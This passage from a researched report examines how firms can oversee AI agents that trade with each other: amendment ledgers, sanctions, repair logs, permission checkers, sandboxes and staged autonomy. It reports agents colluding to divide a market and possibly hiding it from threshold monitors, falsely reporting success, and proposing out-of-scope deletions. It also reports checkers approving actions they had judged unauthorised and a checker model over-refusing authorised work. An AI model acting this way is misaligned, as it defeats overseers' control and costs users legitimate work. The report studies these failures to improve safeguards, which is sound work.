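R4 already requires all three firms to confirm the same text. The ledger adds a check on what that text leaves out. Suppose the 900 is still in escrow when the carrier proposes 3 June:

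| Outstanding duty | Treatment in the amendment |
|---|---|
| The supplier delivers 90 units by 1 June | Replace with 3 June |
| The carrier brings them by 1 June for 80 | Replace with 3 June, same price |
| The escrow service releases the 900 after a signed inspection, or returns it | Carry over |

An agent that considers only the delivery date could easily omit the last row. All three firms might then confirm identical texts that leave unclear what happens to the 900. With the ledger check, the program rejects the incomplete amendment. If the buyer refuses 3 June, the original date still applies and a delivery on 3 June is late, even though the road was closed. The firms could avoid some of these disputes by agreeing beforehand that a confirmed closure extends the deadline by, say, two days. That extension would need no amendment.

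### What the tests of amendments found

To test the ledger check, Wang and colleagues ran agents through 50 cases designed to make them omit a duty, once with the check and once without it. An outcome counted as correct if the final ledger matched the one the case required. The outcome was correct in 37 cases (74%) with the check and 16 (32%) without it. On 50 ordinary cases, 30 outcomes were correct with or without the check.

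Blocking bad amendments explains only part of the gain. In 17 of the 24 cases that succeeded only with the check, the run without it had gone wrong earlier, by looping or stopping too soon. The check's feedback may therefore have helped guide the agents.

Four other comparisons were much less favourable:

| Safeguard removed | Correct with all safeguards (of 50) | Correct without this one (of 50) |
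|---|---|---|
| Including duties that aren't due yet | 1 | 10 |
| Changing old and new duties in one step | 0 | 0 |
| All affected firms sign before closing | 31 | 37 |
| Several safeguards at once | 30 | 41 |

Only the first difference is statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and it favors the runs without the safeguard. The logs aren't detailed enough to show whether the safeguard blocked legitimate progress or the runs without it succeeded by an unsafe shortcut. None of the 40 follow-up runs succeeded. The agents had asked the wrong firm to confirm a new freight charge, and the simulation didn't let them replace the mistaken confirmation. The experiment therefore doesn't support including duties that aren't due yet, and the case for protecting the 900 in escrow rests on the argument above.

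Agents also struggle to write valid amendments. In an earlier test with the same model, the system accepted only one of 62 proposals. Of the rest, 45 treated a duty in a way the rules didn't allow, often by inventing a "postponement", and 16 were malformed. A comparison with a second implementation, built from separate modules, found 53 and 54 correct results in 477 cases each. This comparison provides little evidence about amendments, because the agents attempted only one and it failed.

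Wang and colleagues report one complete success, in which three agents made an agreement, amended it after a route closed, delivered 75 units, paid the right amounts and closed the contract. They had developed the system on this known case and stopped after it worked, so the run shows that the procedure can succeed but not how often. The first deadline could not be met because the contract took effect one time step before delivery was due and shipping took two. The buyer later waived the delay. All these tests used simulated firms whose approvals came from trusted software, so they left out the slow human decisions that real amendments often need.

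### Correcting agents that keep breaking rules

The repair of e6 deals with one breach. If agents trade every day, the firms also need a way to make repeat offenders comply. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested public sanctions on pairs of agents that ran competing firms. In each round, both agents chose how much of two products to make, and a larger total supply lowered the price. The agents could earn more by quietly dividing the market, each specialising in one product.

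A program with fixed thresholds looked for signs of this in public market data. Everyone knew the rules and the penalties:

- The first response was a warning without a fine.
- Continued violations brought fines of 35%, 75% and finally 100% of the round's profit, with a minimum of $200.
- As a last resort, the program suspended a firm from the market for several rounds.
- Warnings and suspensions expired. A fined firm earned credits after two rounds of better conduct and could use them to reduce its penalty.

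The study compared this system with no rules and with a written ban in the agents' prompts, using 90 runs of each:

| Rules | Average collusion (0 to 4) | Runs with severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1 | 50.0% |
| Ban in the prompt | 3.0 | 44.4% |
| Public sanctions | 1.8 | 5.6% |

The idea behind the penalties is that collusion stops paying when

chance of a sanction × cost of the sanction ≥ extra profit from collusion

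If collusion brings an extra 100 and the program catches it half the time, the sanction has to cost at least 200.

Across the 90 runs, the program issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, but only 30 credits. The comparison can't separate the effect of the paths back to good standing from that of the fines, but with so few credits, the fines probably had the larger effect. The score also measures much the same market patterns that triggered the sanctions, so agents that learned to divide the market less visibly would look reformed. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues warn that agents may exploit fixed thresholds.

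*Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (Alqithami, 2025) studied larger groups, mostly of 10 to 100 agents. The agents were simple learning programs, not language models, and they shared a limited resource or contributed to a common fund. The paper's system monitors behaviour for a statistical shift, estimates which agents caused it, and then changes their rewards or directly alters how they act.

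The system seems to have been much better at finding the culprit than at correcting the group. When some agents turned hostile, it raised an alarm after a median of 71 steps, in runs of 2,000 steps. With 10% of the agents hostile, its top suspect was right in 97% of the cases in which it produced a score. The median reduction in violations was only 11.9%, and with 500 agents and no hostile ones, it was 1.5%.

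Tests with parts of the system switched off help to explain this. In groups of ten agents, 52.0% of actions broke the rules without the system and 41.1% with it. Without attribution the figure returned to 52.0%, so the improvement depended on identifying which agents to correct. Changing only the agents' rewards also left it at 52.0%, while changing their behaviour directly produced the whole improvement. The buyer can change its own agents' behaviour this way, but not the supplier's. Between firms, sanctions like those in the market study are more practical, provided both sides have agreed to them. A hard limit on each action prevented all violations by construction, so a monitor is a good choice wherever a rule can be enforced that way.

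### Showing who made the repair

A log that names only culprits gives an incomplete picture of how agents behave. The firms may also want to know which agents notice problems and fix them. For e6, the log could continue like this:

| Question | Entry | Signed by |
|---|---|---|
| Who noticed? | e7: The buyer's audit agent reported that e6 had no signed inspection record. | Buyer |
| Who acted? | e8: The supplier's agent ordered the transfer of 900 to escrow, citing e6 and e7. | Supplier |
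| What changed? | e9: The escrow account received 900 from the supplier. | Escrow service |
| What confirmed it? | e10: The inspector certified all 90 units, and the escrow service released the 900. | Inspector and escrow service |

The links between entries matter as much as the entries, because without the reference to e6, the transfer at e8 could be an unrelated deposit. *Always-On Agents* (2026) recommends linking every outside effect to the records that justified it. With these links, the buyer can find every payment that relied on e5 if e5 turns out to be wrong. The signatures of the escrow service and the inspector are necessary because agents often report success without achieving it, as the file-copying experiment showed.

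An auditor can also apply the counterfactual test for faults to repairs. If the buyer's monthly accounts would have revealed the missing record anyway, the audit agent made the repair faster but wasn't the only reason it happened. If the agent that caused a breach also repairs it, the log should record both facts, because rewarding repairs alone would encourage agents to create problems they can easily fix. In the market study, credits could only reduce a penalty, which limits this incentive.

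No study appears to have measured how accurately an auditor can name the agent behind a repair. Guo and colleagues' system labels some decisions as repairs, but its reported accuracy is for finding faults. Few studies examine the repairs themselves. Of the 435 works reviewed in *Always-On Agents*, only 27 offered any way to roll back, and none tested whether a system could reverse a tool's effects after the authority for them had lapsed. Researchers could measure how well auditors attribute repairs by adapting the benchmarks with planted errors. They would plant a violation, have a known agent repair it, and ask an auditor to identify that agent from the log.

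## Using rules to widen what agents may do

A precise rule can give an agent more freedom when it replaces a cruder one. Suppose the buyer wants to protect its budget of 1,000 and caps every payment at 500. Compare this cap with R1:

| Proposed commitments | Cap of 500 per payment | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| 900 for goods, then 80 for carriage | Refuses the 900 | Allows both, total 980 |
| 400, then 400, then 400 | Allows all three, total 1,200 | Refuses the third |

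The cap blocks the order the buyer wants and still lets the agent overspend. R1 permits the order and protects the budget because it limits total spending, which is what the buyer cares about. The drawback of R1 is that a single mistaken payment can exceed 500, though R2 reduces this risk for goods.

R1 can also replace human approval. If a person had to approve every commitment, a carrier's surcharge of 15 would wait until someone was free, but under R1 the monitor accepts it at once. The buyer needs a person only for requests that R1 does not allow.

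### Forbidding only what must be forbidden

In the 1980s, the control theorists Ramadge and Wonham worked out how to find the least restrictive controller that keeps a system safe. Their theory separates events the controller can prevent from events it can't. A maximally permissive controller keeps the system out of every forbidden state and forbids no more than any other controller that does so.

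For a small example, suppose the buyer has ordered the goods and can choose between two carriers. One charges a fixed 80. The other charges 60, but its contract lets it add a fuel surcharge of 60 without asking. The system has five states:

| State | Committed so far | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | The agent books the fixed-price carrier (to B) or the open-price carrier (to C) |
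| B | 980 | The agent orders packaging for 15 (to D) |
| C | 960 | The carrier adds its surcharge (to E) |
| D | 995 | Nothing |
| E | 1,020 | Nothing, and the buyer has broken R1 |

The monitor can prevent the agent's actions but not the carrier's surcharge. The calculation works backwards from the breach:

1. Mark E as unsafe.
2. Mark any state from which an event the monitor can't prevent leads to a marked state. The surcharge leads from C to E, so this marks C.
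3. Repeat until there is nothing new to mark. A stays unmarked, because the monitor can prevent the booking that leads from A to C.
4. Block every agent action that leads from an unmarked state to a marked one.

The resulting controller blocks only the open-price booking. No safe controller can forbid less, because the carrier alone decides what happens after C. A controller that also banned packaging would be just as safe but needlessly strict, and one that banned both carriers would leave the goods in the supplier's warehouse.

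A monitor that compared only the current total, 960, with the limit would make the opposite mistake and allow the open-price booking. To avoid this, R1 has to count the highest price the contract allows, which is 900 + 60 + 60 = 1,020.

Ramadge and Wonham's theory guarantees a single maximally permissive controller if the controller can observe every event. If some events are hidden, there may be several such controllers, each allowing something the others forbid. Computing a controller also requires a complete list of states and events, and the number of states grows quickly as processes are combined. Ten independent orders with five states each have 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, combined states. Firms can therefore use the method for a payment process, but hardly for everything an agent might do on the open internet.

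The definition is still useful for judging a policy. The two FORGE policies tested on AgentDojo let through similarly few attacks, but agents completed nearly twice as many tasks under one as under the other. Proof-carrying contracts also come close to the ideal by letting the agent follow any plan whose steps it can prove compliant.

### Stating the limits an automatic checker should apply

Many coding agents now have an automatic mode in which a second language model, the permission checker, approves or blocks actions in place of the user. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code to test whether such checkers recognise actions that the user hasn't authorised.

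Each agent attempted 128 tasks such as cancelling jobs, restarting services and deleting old files. The benchmark defines which objects the agent may change in each task, but the requests are often deliberately vague about this. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets but doesn't say whose. The agent proposed deleting another user's files, and the checker approved.

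Yang and colleagues recorded 143 such out-of-scope actions. They then resubmitted the actions to the checkers without running them, once with the original request and once with a sentence stating the permitted scope. For the file task, the sentence allowed deletion only of files in the development environment that belonged to the user "alex" and the project "auth".

| Checker | Out-of-scope actions approved during the tasks | Approved on resubmission, original request | Approved with scope stated | Authorised actions blocked, original request | Blocked with scope stated |
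|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The range for Codex comes from two runs. Its drop in blocked authorised actions could be due to chance, but the other improvements are statistically clear. The same sentence made the checkers both stricter and more permissive because it made the limit explicit.

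For 132 of the 143 actions, neither the request nor the agent's tool results contained the rule that put the action out of scope. The paper's abstract presents the fall from 67–92% to 8–26% as a result for these 132 actions, but the underlying table covers all 143. Either way, most of the checker's original mistakes came more from missing rules than from poor judgement.

Using a stronger model as the checker didn't fix this. Codex approved 82 of its 84 out-of-scope actions instead of 77, and Qwen Code approved 26 of 35 instead of 25. Claude Code's approvals fell from 10 to 1 of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to answer at the second stage, which the product treats as a block. With that model, Claude Code also blocked 134 of 224 authorised actions in a separate set of tasks, up from 23.

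Showing checkers what the agent's tools had returned helped only when the checkers had also been given the rules. The fact that a file belongs to somebody else is useful to a checker only if it has also been told that ownership matters. Across ten model settings, adding the tool results changed the share of out-of-scope actions that checkers approved from 58% to 62% under the original requests, and from 9% to 2% when the scope was stated.

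The agents also performed better when they repeated all 128 tasks with the scope stated. None proposed an out-of-scope action, and the share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code, from 34% to 99% for Codex and from 21% to 49% for Qwen Code.

These results show the best case. Yang and colleagues derived the scope sentences from the benchmark's own answers, so the sentences were complete and correct, whereas a busy user's instructions will often be incomplete or wrong. The tests of out-of-scope actions included no attackers, and the tasks came from one benchmark designed to be ambiguous.

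Even with perfect sentences, some checkers recognised a breach and approved it anyway. In one run, Codex rated 30 out-of-scope actions low for authorisation and medium for risk, then approved 16 of them, usually on the grounds that the effect was small or reversible. A sentence that names an environment, an owner and a project is almost a formal rule, and a deterministic monitor that could look up those three fields would have refused all 16.

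### How far developers have reduced permission requests

Developers have used two methods to make agents interrupt users less often. A sandbox sets a fixed boundary, such as a folder the agent may change and a list of servers it may contact, and the operating system enforces it. An automatic checker judges individual actions. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing reduced permission requests by 84% in the company's internal use.

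Codex combines the two methods. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate this with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI:

- 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval.
- 720 needed to cross its boundary. With manual approval, each would have interrupted the user.
- The automatic checker approved 713 of the 720 and denied 7.
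- After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after three it stopped to ask the user.

The checker reduced interruptions from 720 to 3, in line with the roughly 200-fold reduction that Trębacz and colleagues report overall. But most of the 10,000 actions needed no judgement because the boundary already allowed them. OpenAI's *Auto-review* therefore advises users to fix the boundary first if too many ordinary actions need review.

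Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) suggests that people asked to approve an agent's actions miss most of the dangerous ones, so interrupting them less often may lose little protection. Users approved 97% of permission requests, but most requests are harmless, so the company ran a test. It had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while the automatic checker blocked 937 (89%). Testers who had already seen 50 or more requests refused only about 5%.

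The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at stake, so they may have been less careful than users with real projects. The company also sells the product. Still, a gap of 75 percentage points is too large to dismiss, and it weakens the case for asking a person about everything.

Claude Code's checker blocked 89% of dangerous commands here but approved more than half of the out-of-scope actions in the study by Yang and colleagues. This is probably because a command can be recognised as dangerous without knowing what the user wants, whereas deleting the wrong person's old files looks just like deleting the right person's. Anthropic's earlier evaluation, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, supports this explanation. It reports that the checker blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions.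 In most of the misses that the company examined, the checker had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be between about 8% and 30%.

Unlike a sandbox boundary, an automatic checker isn't deterministic. Trębacz and colleagues don't expect such systems to offer firm guarantees, and they report that testers misled their own checker. For the three-firm order, this suggests putting R1 to R4 in the monitor and using an automatic checker only for actions the rules leave open.

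### Moving an action to a freer tier

A firm may not know at the start how much freedom an agent can handle. It can begin with narrow permissions and widen them as evidence comes in. Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026), in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, divide an agent's possible actions into three tiers and illustrate them with a system that prepares hospital patients for discharge. The last column applies the same tiers to the buyer:

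| Tier | Hospital system | Buyer's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous: acts without review | Compares medication lists | Accepts a surcharge that keeps the total within 1,000 |
| Advisory: proposes, and a person decides | Drafts discharge instructions | Proposes a new supplier |
| Prohibited: never acts, whatever its instructions | Signs discharge orders | Changes the limit in R1 |

If for six months the buyer's staff approve every supplier the agent proposes, they might move part of that task, such as choosing among suppliers already on a list, into the autonomous tier. The evidence applies to the agent as it was then, so Arora and colleagues require new tests of every tier boundary when the underlying model changes. They developed the scheme with two experienced practitioners and haven't yet tested it on a working system.

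### Revising rules from marked examples

Rules can also become wider or narrower automatically. Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AUTOSPEC*, start with rules written by experts and revise them using recorded runs that people have marked safe or unsafe:

1. The program applies the current rules to the runs and collects the errors, which are false alarms on safe runs and missed unsafe runs.
2. A logic-learning system looks for the smallest combination of conditions that separates the missed runs from the false alarms.
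3. The program turns these conditions into possible edits, such as an exception to an existing rule or an additional rule.
4. It tests the edits on all the marked runs, keeps the best and starts again, until no edit helps or it reaches a set limit.

In the running example, the original rule flags every network call. Nine of the false alarms come from scripts that install software packages, so the program adds an exception for package managers. The program then finds that the rule misses a script that reads login credentials and contacts an outside server by another route, so it adds a rule against that combination. The first change widens what the agent may do, the second narrows it, and an auditor can read both.

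Ma and colleagues tested the method on agents that run program code and on simulated household robots:

| | False alarms before | False alarms after | Unsafe runs missed before | Unsafe runs missed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program code | 31 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Household robots | 0 | 4 | 35 | 3 |

Only the code agents gained freedom. The experts' rules for the robots had been too lax, so the revision mostly tightened them.

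These figures are probably optimistic. Ma and colleagues describe them as results on separate test runs, but the robot figures imply 52 unsafe runs, which is every unsafe run in that dataset. In a more informative test, the program learned from 70% of the runs and was tested on the other 30%. On code, the revised rules caught 91.7% of the unsafe runs with no false alarms. On the robot tasks, they caught 88.9%, and one alarm in five was false. The runs came from benchmarks and generated tasks, not from live users.

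The method depends heavily on who marks the examples. Ma and colleagues propose using the approvals and rejections that users already give, but in their experiments people marked the runs specifically for this purpose. If a firm used everyday approvals and rejections instead, and its users were as inattentive as Anthropic's testers, the program would learn from data in which people had approved most of the dangerous commands, and it would write exceptions for those commands. A smaller set of carefully examined examples would be a much better basis for widening a rule.

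### Acne prescriptions in Utah

A pilot in Utah shows how a regulator can widen an AI system's authority in stages. In October 2026, Nolla Health announced that the state had authorised its AI to issue first prescriptions for acne. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of physician review. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) reports that the programme covers mild to moderate acne and refers severe or complex cases to a doctor.

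| Stage | Patients | Physician's role |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians approve every prescription before the patient receives it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a sample, and every case with a side effect or an escalation |

Bruce describes the last stage as a weekly sample, while ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), which quotes the company, reports it as 10% of prescriptions each month. The AI can move to the next stage only if it agrees with physicians in 95% of cases, it causes no serious adverse events, and the state approves in writing.

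The pilot can allow this freedom because it covers only a short list of low-risk treatments. A blanket ban on AI prescribing would have prevented the pilot, and general permission would have required evidence on thousands of drugs. With so few treatments, the state can learn something useful from a few hundred patients.

It still can't learn very much from the first 100. Suppose the AI makes no errors at all in stage 1. If its true error rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰. To find the highest rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

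(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

A system that makes an error in 3% of cases has about a one in twenty chance of getting through the first stage without one. The 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of error-free cases, so it falls to about 0.6% after 500 such cases.

The actual requirement for agreement is looser. If the AI agreed with the physicians in exactly 95 of 100 cases, its true rate of disagreement could be as high as about 10%. Some of these disagreements may be reasonable differences of opinion, and an unsuitable acne cream usually does limited harm. The same evidence would be far too weak for a drug that can kill or for an agent that makes irreversible payments.

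Sampling in the last stage also misses some errors. If the AI issued 1,000 prescriptions in a month and 10 were wrong, a random sample of 100 would contain none of them about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). The reviews of side effects would catch some of the missed errors, but not a harmless treatment that doesn't work.

All these calculations assume that later patients resemble the earlier ones and that the AI stays the same. If the company replaced the model after patient 500, the earlier record would provide little evidence about the new model.

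### Taking permissions back

One objection to widening permissions is that they are easier to grant than to withdraw. Claude Code's settings provide some evidence for this. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that always allows certain commands, and that the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules allow any Python program, which amounts to allowing almost anything. Users have little reason to remove a rule, because adding it immediately saves them some interruptions and removing it brings no visible benefit.

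Automatic mode ignores such broad rules, so users lose those permissions while they use it. The rules remain in the settings file and apply again when the user returns to another mode.

In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, the health law professor Michelle Mello warns that after saying yes to one use of AI in medicine, "we end up admitting a much larger presence" than anyone had intended. Utah first let Doctronic's AI renew prescriptions for chronic conditions, then allowed another company to renew some psychiatric drugs.

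However, Utah's programmes show that permission need not expand automatically. After five months, Doctronic's AI was still in its first stage, and physicians agreed with 91% of its recommendations to renew prescriptions, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. That rate would miss the acne pilot's 95% target, although the two programmes may measure agreement differently.

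The acne pilot's legal terms make it even easier to withdraw permission. Under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the permission ends after 12 months unless the parties extend it, whereas a rule in a settings file stays until someone deletes it. The permission covers only the services in the company's proposal, and every party must sign any change to that proposal. The company also can't use its terms of service to escape liability for harm the AI causes.

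The buyer could likewise let its agent choose among listed suppliers for three months, with the permission ending early if an audit finds a payment that broke R2. A program can apply both conditions, so nobody has to make the unpopular decision to withdraw the permission. Orders already in progress would still need the barriers that Zhu and Wang describe.

Renewal would still depend on people. A manager who renews permissions as routinely as users approve prompts would make the expiry date pointless. The buyer also has to keep staff who know how to choose a supplier, or it may be unable to withdraw the permission without stopping its orders.
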